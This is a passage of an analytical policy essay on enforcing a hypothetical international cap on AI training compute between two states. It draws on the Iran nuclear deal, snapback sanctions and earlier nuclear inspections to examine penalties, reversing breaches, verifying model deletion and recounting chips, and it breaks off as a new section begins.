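| Length of suspension | Cost to B if A always catches it | Value of the agreement with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.80 | 29.1 |
| 2 rounds | 3.42 | 28.4 |
| 3 rounds | 4.88 | 27.8 |
| 10 rounds | 11.72 | 25.5 |
| Forever | 18.00 | 23.8 |

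Every extra round of suspension makes the agreement worth less to both states, because false alarms will sometimes trigger a suspension when nobody has cheated. A should therefore choose the shortest suspension that deters B. Two rounds are still enough if the verification body catches only 90% of violations, because B's expected loss from cheating is then 2.68. If false alarms rose to 20% of compliant rounds, A would need three, so better inspections would let A use shorter suspensions.

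The model's weak point when applied to AI is that B's gain lasts only one round, whereas a real cheater keeps the forbidden AI system. If cheating were worth 6 points instead of 2, A would need a four-round suspension. If it were worth more than 18, no suspension would be long enough, and A would have to stop the training run.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) tested how people behave in such a game when moves can go wrong. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play for money, anonymously and by computer. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing with the same partner. In the main versions, each player's chosen move had a 1/8 chance of being flipped by the computer. Players knew when the computer had flipped their own move but not when it had flipped their partner's, so they could not tell a mistake from a betrayal.

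Where the payoffs could sustain cooperation, players cooperated 49–61% of the time, compared with 32% where they could not. They were also slow to retaliate, still cooperating in 63–77% of rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. After cooperation broke down, they returned to it in 18–33% of the rounds that immediately followed, compared with 6–28% without errors. The successful strategies let a first defection pass, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. One common strategy was to punish once after two defections.

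Which strategies people used is open to dispute. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data in *It's Payback Time* and found that a different strategy explained most of the play previously attributed to "tit-for-tat", which copies the partner's last move. When players in a related experiment by Rand and Fudenberg could see what a partner had meant to do, cooperation returned to about the level of games without errors. An inspector who can tell a clerk's mistake from a state programme would help A and B for the same reason.

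These players stood to lose a few dollars, and no single defection could ruin them. Their results therefore support waiting to suspend the cap, but not waiting to send inspectors.

### The American exit and Iran's steps, 2018–2020

On 8 May 2018 Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear agreement, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected to the terms, which let several limits expire and left out Iran's missiles. The United States reimposed its sanctions in two batches, in August and November, without first using the agreement's dispute procedure.

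Iran waited a year before announcing, on 8 May 2019, that it would stop observing some of the limits. It gave the remaining members 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links, and then took a further step about every two months.

| Announced | Limit that Iran stopped observing |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stocks of low-enriched uranium and heavy water |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67% |
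| September 2019 | Research and development on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at the underground site at Fordow |
| January 2020 | Number of centrifuges |

Inspectors stayed in the country, and Iran said it would reverse the steps if it received the promised relief, although some would prove harder to undo than others. Iran claimed the right to reduce its compliance under two paragraphs of the agreement. In paragraph 26, Iran had said it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 lets a member do the same if the dispute procedure leaves its complaint unresolved. Iran said it had raised its complaint through that procedure. Britain, France and Germany denied this and said Iran had no such right.

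Iran had the better argument about who broke the agreement first, but a weaker one for its choice of target. Its steps mainly put pressure on the Europeans, who had not left the agreement and could not make banks and oil buyers defy American sanctions. Under the rules on countermeasures, a state may withhold only what it owes to the state that wronged it, and Iran owed its nuclear limits to all the members. Those rules did not clearly apply anyway, because Washington had always described the agreement as political commitments rather than a treaty. The parties were left arguing over the text of the agreement, which each side read in its own favour.

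### The dispute procedure and snapback

Paragraphs 36 and 37 set out a timetable for complaints:

1. The Joint Commission of members has 15 days to resolve the issue.
2. Foreign ministers then have 15 days. A three-member board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission has five days to consider the opinion.
4. If the issue is still unresolved, the complaining member can stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both.
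5. The council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted. If it does not, the old sanctions return.

The process takes 65 days, unless the members agree to extend the early stages. Its most unusual feature is that the council's final vote is on continuing the sanctions relief. A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here a single veto brings them back, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran by blocking a resolution.

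The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage explains in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that 65 days suited the Iran agreement, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. That would be far too long for B, which could pass the cap in 19 days. Brundage thinks the equivalent for some important changes in AI could be hours or less, though he adds that nobody knows yet.

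The three European governments started the procedure in January 2020 but did not press it while they looked for a settlement. That August the United States tried to trigger snapback itself, arguing that the council's resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the United States had left the agreement two years earlier.

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% and had a stockpile more than 40 times the limit. The right to snapback was due to expire on 18 October. On 28 August the Europeans notified the council but offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. No deal followed, and on 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian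 and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran argued that the notification had no legal force because the Europeans had never completed the earlier stages of the procedure and had not kept their own commitments, and because the United States had caused the crisis by leaving the deal. The Europeans answered that they had begun the procedure in 2020 and that Iran's violations were clear. The objection about the earlier stages had some basis, since the 2020 complaint had petered out. But accepting it would have let Iran escape the sanctions because the Europeans had given diplomacy extra time. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, which made the sanctions weaker because China was Iran's main oil customer.

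Snapback sanctions were quick to impose but will be difficult to lift, because lifting them takes a new Security Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. If A and B copy snapback, they should also specify how the penalties end and whether a state that has suspended its own commitments may still trigger it.

### What AI proposals do about violations

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the most detailed violation clauses. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the agency's council then finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, states must first try milder measures such as trade restrictions,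 visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a similar draft, explains the short deadline by noting that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a reply but AI develops faster. The drafters also hope that quick rulings will persuade states to wait for a ruling before acting. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

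The use of force raises the most serious objections. The draft treaty justifies strikes as self-defence, even before an attack, but many governments reject pre-emptive self-defence, and the articles on state responsibility rule out force as a countermeasure. Members cannot waive that prohibition among themselves, and the draft would apply to countries that never joined. It also lets a single state strike on "credible evidence", with the council reviewing the strike only afterwards. With the error rates assumed earlier for A and B, about half of all first alarms would be false. The draft obliges members not to retaliate against a justified strike, but few governments would keep that promise after one of their data centres had been attacked.

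The drafters answer that unlicensed superintelligence could kill everyone, so waiting may be worse. That argument has force if they are right about the danger, but it is much weaker for a breach like B's, which concerns a cap on training and may not lead to superintelligence. The draft does contain one rule that A could adopt for much milder measures, which is that a state taking protective action must publish what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop.

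Other proposals build the penalty into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking a violator's compute licences or having its chips deactivate themselves. In another version, the members of an agreement jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This would be fast and, if the chips survived intact, easy to reverse. But it would let A shut down much of B's economy, even in an unrelated dispute, and B would make sure that its hidden chips could not be disabled this way. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these mechanisms, assesses only their technical feasibility and sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

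In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that no such switch exists. Great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing state surrender its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Either period would help A only if inspectors stayed until the end, since B's declared chips could pass the cap in under three days.

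Several proposals leave the choice of response open. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists responses ranging from matching the violation to cyber or physical attack, but treats the choice among them as an unsolved problem. Brundage argues more generally that a trusted inspectorate can establish the facts without settling how to respond to a state that refuses to follow the rules. He notes that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed.

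### The terms A should announce

A should publish a list of the measures it is taking and state what B can do to end each one. For instance, A could restore cloud access once inspectors control the hidden site and resume chip sales once they finish a recount. Each measure should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless A publicly renews it. A would then have to justify continuing the penalty, and B would know that a false accusation could not cut off its access indefinitely.

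Suspending the cap needs more care. A could announce the suspension but start no run above 1e26 FLOP for the first 60 days, as Iran gave the Europeans 60 days between its first and second steps. If B has not opened the site by then, A could allow its laboratories to go up to B's 5e26 FLOP. This limit would be easier to defend as proportionate than having no limit, and B would have less to demand that A undo.

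A should not copy the American decision to withhold data and inspections. The United States gave up little by doing so, because Russia had already stopped inspecting, but B's inspectors may still be working in A's data centres. If A sends them home, it loses its best way to prove later that it stayed within the limits it announced.

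## Separating what can be restored from what cannot

By early 2022 Iran had exceeded the limits of its nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in several ways, and a return to the agreement depended on which breaches it could still undo. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits* went through the breaches one at a time that February. Most involved enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%.

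| Breach | Position by late 2021 | How Iran could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 2,182 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%, about 11 times the limit, plus 113.8 kg at up to 20% and 17.7 kg at up to 60% | Ship the excess abroad or dilute it |
| Enrichment level | Up to 60%, against a limit of 3.67% | Stop, and reset the centrifuges |
| Advanced centrifuges | About 1,580 installed at two sites | Dismantle them and store them under IAEA seal |
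| Fordow | Enrichment to 20% at a site where the agreement banned uranium work for 15 years | Stop, then remove the uranium and the piping that linked the centrifuges |
| Inspections | Wider inspection rights suspended since February 2021 | Restore them and hand over the recordings made since |
| Uranium metal | 2.42 kg of natural uranium metal produced, some of it already turned into fuel material | Remove the equipment and ship out the metal |

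The association considered these breaches largely reversible and thought Iran could undo them within about three months, given the political will. Inspectors could confirm some of the steps almost immediately, because monitors on the enrichment equipment would show when Iran dropped back to 3.67%. Other steps required Washington to restore the sanctions waivers that let Iran export uranium.

Iran would keep what it had learned about running advanced centrifuges and making uranium metal. In May 2021 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that Iran could reverse most of its measures fairly easily, but that "you cannot put the genie back into the bottle" with research (Israel Hayom, 2021). In a fuller version of his remarks, from the Crisis Group, he also said that a "linear return to 2015" was no longer possible, though Iran could still keep its activities below the 2015 limits.

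Experts disagreed about how much the knowledge would shorten Iran's breakout time, which the original agreement had kept at about 12 months. The Arms Control Association expected only a slight change. Norman (2022), in *U.S. Sees Iran’s Nuclear Program as Too Advanced to Restore Key Goal*, reported that American officials expected "significantly less than a year". JINSA (2022), an advocacy group critical of the agreement, estimated a breakout time of 6.5 months.

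Much of the disagreement was over stored centrifuges. By JINSA's count, the advanced centrifuges Iran would have stored could do the work of about 8,000 first-generation ones, while the agreement let Iran run only 5,060 of those. The Arms Control Association was less worried because inspectors would notice at once if Iran took the machines out. The Congressional Research Service (2022) cites a former American intelligence official, Eric Brewer, who thought Iran would probably have used the older machines in a dash for a bomb if it had lacked its recent experience. Destroying the stored centrifuges would therefore have won back some of the lost time, at least until Iran built more.

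The Biden administration continued the talks anyway, accepting the old limits even though they would give less protection than before. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* argued that a restored agreement should achieve at least as much as the original. A and B will also have to choose between accepting less protection from their old cap of 1e26 FLOP and insisting on as much as it first gave. If they wait too long, there may be little left to restore. In April 2026 Grossi told reporters that the 2015 agreement "could not constitute a basis" for a new one because Iran's programme had changed too much (UN News, 2026).

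### The same inventory for AI

B's breach left it with hardware, a model and experience. The table lists what it would take to undo each, and also covers a public release of the model, which B has not made but could.

| What B gained or did | What undoing it means | Can B prove that it has finished? |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 hidden chips | Move them to monitored sites or destroy them | Yes, for the chips it hands over, but not that there are no others |
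| Hidden data centre | Open it to inspectors or strip out the equipment | Yes |
| Trained weights | Delete them | No |
| Copies and distilled models | Find and delete every one | No |
| Research findings | Stop using them; nobody can erase them | No |
| Trained staff | Move them to other work | Partly, because inspectors can track and interview people |
| Public release | Nothing works once strangers have downloaded the model | No |

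Barnett (2026) reaches similar judgements in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper. A government can bring back chips it has put in hidden sites if it has the political support, but it may never recover chips that have spread to many owners. Barnett rates algorithmic progress, and the development or release of a dangerous model, as almost impossible to reverse. Researchers are easier to track than their findings, because few of them can advance the frontier and a secret project that recruited them might attract notice.

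The inventory also covers any model that A trained above the cap during its suspension, since A cannot prove deletion either.

A state may gain nothing by undoing a breach without proof. Menton (2024), in *What Iran Should Learn from Iraq’s Escalation Playbook in the 1990s*, recounts that inspectors had dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear weapons infrastructure by the late 1990s. Iraq stopped cooperating with them in 1998. Saddam Hussein assumed that the United States knew the programme was gone, but American officials took his refusal as a sign that he had something to hide. He readmitted inspectors in 2002, but they had only months to change minds before the invasion. B could likewise delete its model without proving it had done so, and still face A's penalties.

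### Why deleting one copy proves little

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code can run the model. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. Training also leaves copies in many places, because developers run many instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, throughout the run.

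Tamper-proof logs from B's 96-day run would not prove that B no longer has the weights either. An engineer with access to the chips might recover the weights by measuring physical signals from them, and B has easier access to its own chips than any thief would. B could also have copied the weights before inspectors arrived. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

A surviving copy would be easy to host. The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes is just enough to hold a one-terabyte model. B's model might be larger, but B could compress it.

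B could also build on a surviving copy without exceeding the cap again. Adapting a finished model to new tasks usually takes less than 1% of the compute of its initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For B's model that is less than 5e24 FLOP, a twentieth of the cap. Distillation might also fit under the cap. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At that ratio B would need 1.5e25 FLOP, which its declared chips could deliver in under ten hours. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a model like B's.

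A should still insist on deletion. One hidden copy on 16 chips can serve only a few users, but using the model across B's economy or armed forces would take many more chips and involve many more people, some of whom might reveal the secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods that need little new technology, though both depend on how many people know it and how loyal they are. Barnett's warning is most serious for a model that could do great harm from a single small cluster, and B's model may not be capable of that.

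The verification body should test the model before B deletes anything, because afterwards nobody can measure what B gained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how one country might examine another's model without stealing it. The tests could run in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. B might also present a weaker model than the one it trained, so inspectors would need to match the model to the records of the forbidden run.

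### What the chips are worth in time

B can return the chips, and a simple formula gives the value of doing so:

Breakout time in seconds = cap ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

For B's hidden chips, 1e26 ÷ (150,000 × 4e14) gives about 1.67 million seconds, or 19 days.

If B handed over 135,000 chips and kept 15,000 hidden, its breakout time would rise to about 193 days. A would have a full year's warning only if B hid no more than about 7,900. The recount therefore has to be accurate to within a few thousand chips out of more than a million.

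The formula measures the time to train a model from scratch. If B kept a copy of the model it has already trained, its breakout time to that level of capability is zero, however many chips it surrenders.

### How better training erodes a restored cap

If training becomes three times as efficient, a run of about 3.3e25 FLOP will produce what used to take 1e26. To get the protection they originally agreed on, A and B would have to lower the cap to match:

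New cap = old cap ÷ efficiency gain

The 150,000 hidden chips would reach 3.3e25 in just over six days instead of 19. If A wanted a year's warning, the number of hidden chips it could tolerate would fall from 7,900 to about 2,600.

Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a gain of roughly two to six times a year. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, guesses ten times a year when all training is included, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability with less compute and found gains of two to 400 times a year, with a median of about ten, but called its method quite unreliable because there was so little data.

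Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because they count different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds progress of only 1.6 times a year. That leaves out gains from better training data, which Ho thinks may account for much of the progress. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

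The table applies four of these rates to A and B. The last column shows how long efficiency would take to rise fivefold, at which point a legal run would match B's model.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Equivalent cap after one year | Time for 150,000 chips to reach it | Time until a run of 1e26 matches B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Gundlach | 6.3e25 | 12 days | 3.4 years |
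| 3 times | Low end of Barnett's range | 3.3e25 | 6 days | 18 months |
| 10 times | Best guess in Epoch AI's article | 1e25 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 60 times | MIRI | 1.7e24 | 8 hours | 5 months |

If progress runs at ten times a year, the equivalent cap would fall after two years to 1e24, the limit in the MIRI draft. Strict caps in published proposals range from 1e24 to 1e27, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, so three years of progress at that rate would span the whole range. A fixed cap in the agreement would therefore make little sense.

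A cap might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many measured gains depend on the scale of training. Ho reports that in one of its experiments the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Developers who cannot scale up would miss further gains of this kind. What B learned from a run of 5e26 FLOP might also be less useful at 1e26, although it would help B in a second breach. But none of the paper's experiments went above 1e18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the cap, so the pattern may not hold for runs near the cap.

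There is also evidence that research would continue under a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various limits, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. If recent trends continued, the median innovation that used substantial compute would need about 1e24 FLOP by 2028, which is 1% of what A and B allow for a single run.

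All these figures assume that B's model does not speed up B's own research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a case in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Progress then accelerates by itself only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the paper's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training runs and experiments, which a cap would restrict. Still, the result gives A a reason to ask what B has been using its model for.

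### Gains from running a model for longer

A training cap does not cover the compute used to run a model, for instance to let it work on a problem for longer or to pick the best of many answers. Ho estimates that early "reasoning" models, trained to work through problems step by step, did as well on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute.

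Running models is getting cheaper too. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), partly because of better hardware and competition between firms. Tadepalli cites an estimate that algorithms alone account for a factor of 3.22 a year on a test of graduate-level science. That estimate has a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 and comes from a small set of openly published models.

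B's declared chips can therefore do more each year with models it already has, even if B never breaks the cap again. Lowering the training cap would not prevent this. Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a lot of compute each time the model runs, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. Inspectors would then have to check how B runs its models as well as how it trains them.

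### Remedies for what B cannot give back

A could ask for a longer agreement, perhaps extended by the time B spent in breach. This is easy to write down and burdens B little at first, but B's advantage is greatest on the day it returns to the limits. The extra time comes at the end, when a fixed cap will protect A least.

Lowering the cap addresses the lost protection more directly, but the parties would have to agree on a rate. The estimates in the table imply caps from 6.3e25 down to 1.7e24 after one year, nearly a fortyfold difference. A lower cap also makes small hidden clusters more dangerous. At 1.7e24, about 130 hidden chips could complete a forbidden run within a year, so inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites. Restrictions on research, such as those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would slow efficiency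 gains but are harder to verify. A might also object that a lower cap binds both states when only B cheated. B could accept a lower cap than A's for a few years, but it would still have its model.

Another option is to let A train one model of 5e26 FLOP under supervision. That would remove B's advantage, but it would create a second model of the kind the agreement was meant to prevent, and nobody could verify its deletion either. Other states might then demand the same. Waiting would be safer. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, A could legally match B's model after about eight months, provided that B did not improve it in the meantime. This works only if the cap stays at 1e26. If the parties lower it in step with efficiency, A will never legally catch up, so they have to decide whether keeping the balance between them matters more than limiting how capable any model becomes.

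B could instead share the benefits of its model. For example, A's hospitals and laboratories could use the model in a monitored data centre without receiving its weights. Scher and Thiergart think strong security around a single site is a promising way to monitor how a model is used. This arrangement would compensate A but keep the forbidden model in service and reward B for training it. A could not be sure that B was sharing the best version, and B would worry that A's developers were distilling the model.

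Closer monitoring could stop B from making full use of what it kept, even though B would still have it. Grossi drew the same conclusion about Iran, where he thought verification was the only way to check what a country did with its knowledge. Monitoring B would mean examining the workloads on its large clusters, including the models it runs, and interviewing the staff who worked on the forbidden run. The main objection is that much of the technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure power use, but says a state could probably get around all of these until researchers make substantial progress. This access could also expose B's commercial and military secrets.

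A should nevertheless put monitoring first, because the other remedies depend on it. A lower cap is useless if inspectors cannot tell how the chips are being used, and A can wait for legal training to catch up only if it knows that B is not moving further ahead. The parties could then review the cap every six months, using the latest efficiency estimates, and apply any reduction to both states. B's extra obligations should be the inspections of its clusters and staff, with an end date based on how long A needs to match the forbidden model.

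## Re-establishing the count after a gap in monitoring

Inspectors entering a country for the first time need to establish which chips it has on one particular day, and can then record each change as it happens. Inspectors who return after a gap also have to work out what happened while they were away, and most of the records belong to the state that shut them out. B knows how many chips it bought, where it put them and what they computed. A's chip makers know part of this, and the verification body knows little beyond what B and the sellers tell it.

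Inspectors call an unbroken monitoring record "continuity of knowledge". While they have one, they can check a sealed store by looking at the seal. Once the record is broken, they have to measure the contents again, and some activity during the gap may have left no measurable trace.

### How the record of Iran's programme broke

In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend the wider inspections under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Two days before the suspension took effect in February 2021, Iran and the IAEA announced a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" lasting up to three months. According to the Arms Control Association, an unpublished annex listed the monitoring that would continue. Cameras at Iran's declared sites would keep recording, and Iran would hold the footage. The Iran Primer's *Iran, Nuclear Watchdog Reach Deal on Monitoring* reports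 that Iran promised to hand over the memory cards if the United States lifted its sanctions, and otherwise to delete the footage.

The understanding preserved evidence that nobody could have recreated later, but it also let Iran bargain with that evidence. It was extended by a month in May and lapsed on 24 June. A new deal in September gave the IAEA access to its equipment again. By then, confidence in maintaining the record "had been declining over time", Grossi told the agency's board in remarks quoted by the International Crisis Group. In November he complained that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of a centrifuge workshop at Karaj. He said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the agency could not finish restoring its surveillance of the programme without access to the workshop.

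In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main rotating parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

The uranium count remained more reliable because inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the 60% uranium whenever Iran detached a cylinder of it from the machines. Only a small share of the total stockpile figure relied on Iran's own estimates. Inspectors who arrived late at an enrichment plant could still find its product there. A newly made chip is more like a finished centrifuge, which could have left its workshop for anywhere in the country by the time inspectors arrived.

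Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The United States bombed three sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. Its last estimate, given in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), was 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. This included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and would explain them later. Iran may therefore have moved the uranium before the sites were bombed.

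Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the arrangement in November. New American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 then interrupted the few visits that Iran still allowed. When the agency reported again on 13 November 2026, it could not confirm the following:

- The location or condition of the 440.9 kg, or of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.
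- Whether Iran had diverted any declared material from peaceful use.
- The exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds uranium. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* notes that inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started.

The agency's June report had already added that it knew neither how many centrifuges Iran has nor whether Iran is still making them.

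Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By November 2026, they had not checked Iran's for 17 months. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material, but could not show what the vehicles were doing there. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

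None of this proves that Iran has diverted anything, since we would expect a missing record either way. Iran also rejects blame for the gap. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. He has a point about June 2025, when bombs drove the inspectors out. But Iran itself took down the cameras in 2022, so the centrifuge record could no longer be restored three years before the first strike.

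Iran's uranium record may still be recoverable, as Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, explains in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025). The agency has data from just before the strikes, including a count of tagged storage cylinders by quantity and enrichment. The uranium enriched to 60% would fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. Inspectors could check surviving cylinders against the list, then help Iran recover uranium from the rubble and sort it by enrichment. Some doubt about the quantity would remain where a bomb had scattered the contents. For A and B, the most valuable document after a gap would be the last good inventory, with serial numbers, and the verification body should keep a copy outside both countries.

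### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory that October. It did not mention that it had already dismantled six nuclear weapons. To judge whether the inventory was complete, inspectors had to reconstruct the output of a pilot enrichment plant that had closed in 1990 after more than a decade of operation. They used the plant's operating records to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out, and at first the figures did not balance.

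In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. His government opened the former weapons sites and offered inspectors access anywhere, within reason. It had destroyed many of the programme's design documents, but the plant records survived, and inspectors could now trace the uranium into the weapons and back out. That September the agency reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. The amount the plant could have made was consistent with the amount South Africa declared, though the agency had not produced an exact count.

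North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, covered about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim using samples from its Yongbyon complex. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same process. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

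In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, based on American satellite images. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The following year it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. An agreement in October 1994 froze the plant but postponed the full accounting, which never took place.

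South Africa's and North Korea's first nuclear declarations both failed to add up. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted a clean record, while North Korea destroyed evidence when follow-up questions became specific. An initial mismatch is therefore only weak evidence that a state is hiding something, and its reaction to follow-up questions is a better indication.

B's case is harder than either in one respect, because a chip carries almost no trace of the calculations it performed last year. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the americium clock. They would depend on logs, saved files, electricity records and witnesses, and B could tamper with the records or silence the witnesses.

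### Freezing, declaring and counting

The table gives the order of work for B. The readiness ratings for taps, sensors and reruns follow *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews. The other ratings are judgements.

| Step | What happens | What it reveals beyond compliance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | B stops moving chips, deleting files and running the hidden site | Which work B most wants to continue | Ready |
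| New declaration | B lists every chip, its past locations and all large training runs | Suppliers, military users | Ready |
| Chip census | Inspectors read serial numbers and test a sample | Size and layout of each site | Ready, but laborious |
| Reconciliation | Inspectors compare the census with production and sales records | Factory output, customers, smuggling routes | Good for imports, weaker for B's own factories |
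| Power and network data | Inspectors examine old meter records, then install sensors and taps | When a site is busy; taps may expose models and data | Meter records ready; sensors and taps need development |
| Past workloads | Inspectors rerun samples of declared training | Code, data and weights, unless protected | Research stage |
| Sealing | Inspectors switch off surplus chips, seal them and film them | B's spare capacity | Ready |

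The freeze has to come first because B could overwrite the storage at the hidden site in an afternoon, erasing the training logs and the saved copies of the model. North Korea similarly destroyed evidence of its reactor's history when it removed the fuel rods. B should power down the chips there but keep the storage intact, and inspectors should seal the rooms before any argument about what the files contain.

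The new declaration should cover the past as well as the present. A list of today's chips would let B correct the total without explaining where the 150,000 had been or who had used them. B should also have a short period, perhaps 30 days, to correct the declaration without further penalty. South Africa's most important disclosure, that it had built nuclear weapons, came 17 months after its first inventory, and it would probably have come later if the admission had brought new sanctions.

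Counting 1,100,000 declared chips is tedious but feasible. If they were all H100s in the usual servers of eight, there would be 137,500 servers. Fifty teams that each checked 200 servers a day would finish in two weeks. B could try to have the same chips counted at two sites, so either the freeze must hold until the teams have counted every site, or they must seal each server as they go.

B could also fill some servers with broken or dummy chips and move the working ones elsewhere. Inspectors can counter this by choosing chips at random and making each one complete a timed calculation. If 1% of the declared chips (11,000) were fake, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% were fake, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. But the census covers only the sites on B's list. To find out whether there are other sites, inspectors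 have to compare the census count with the number of chips B acquired.

### The chip balance

The basic sum is the one that exposed B:

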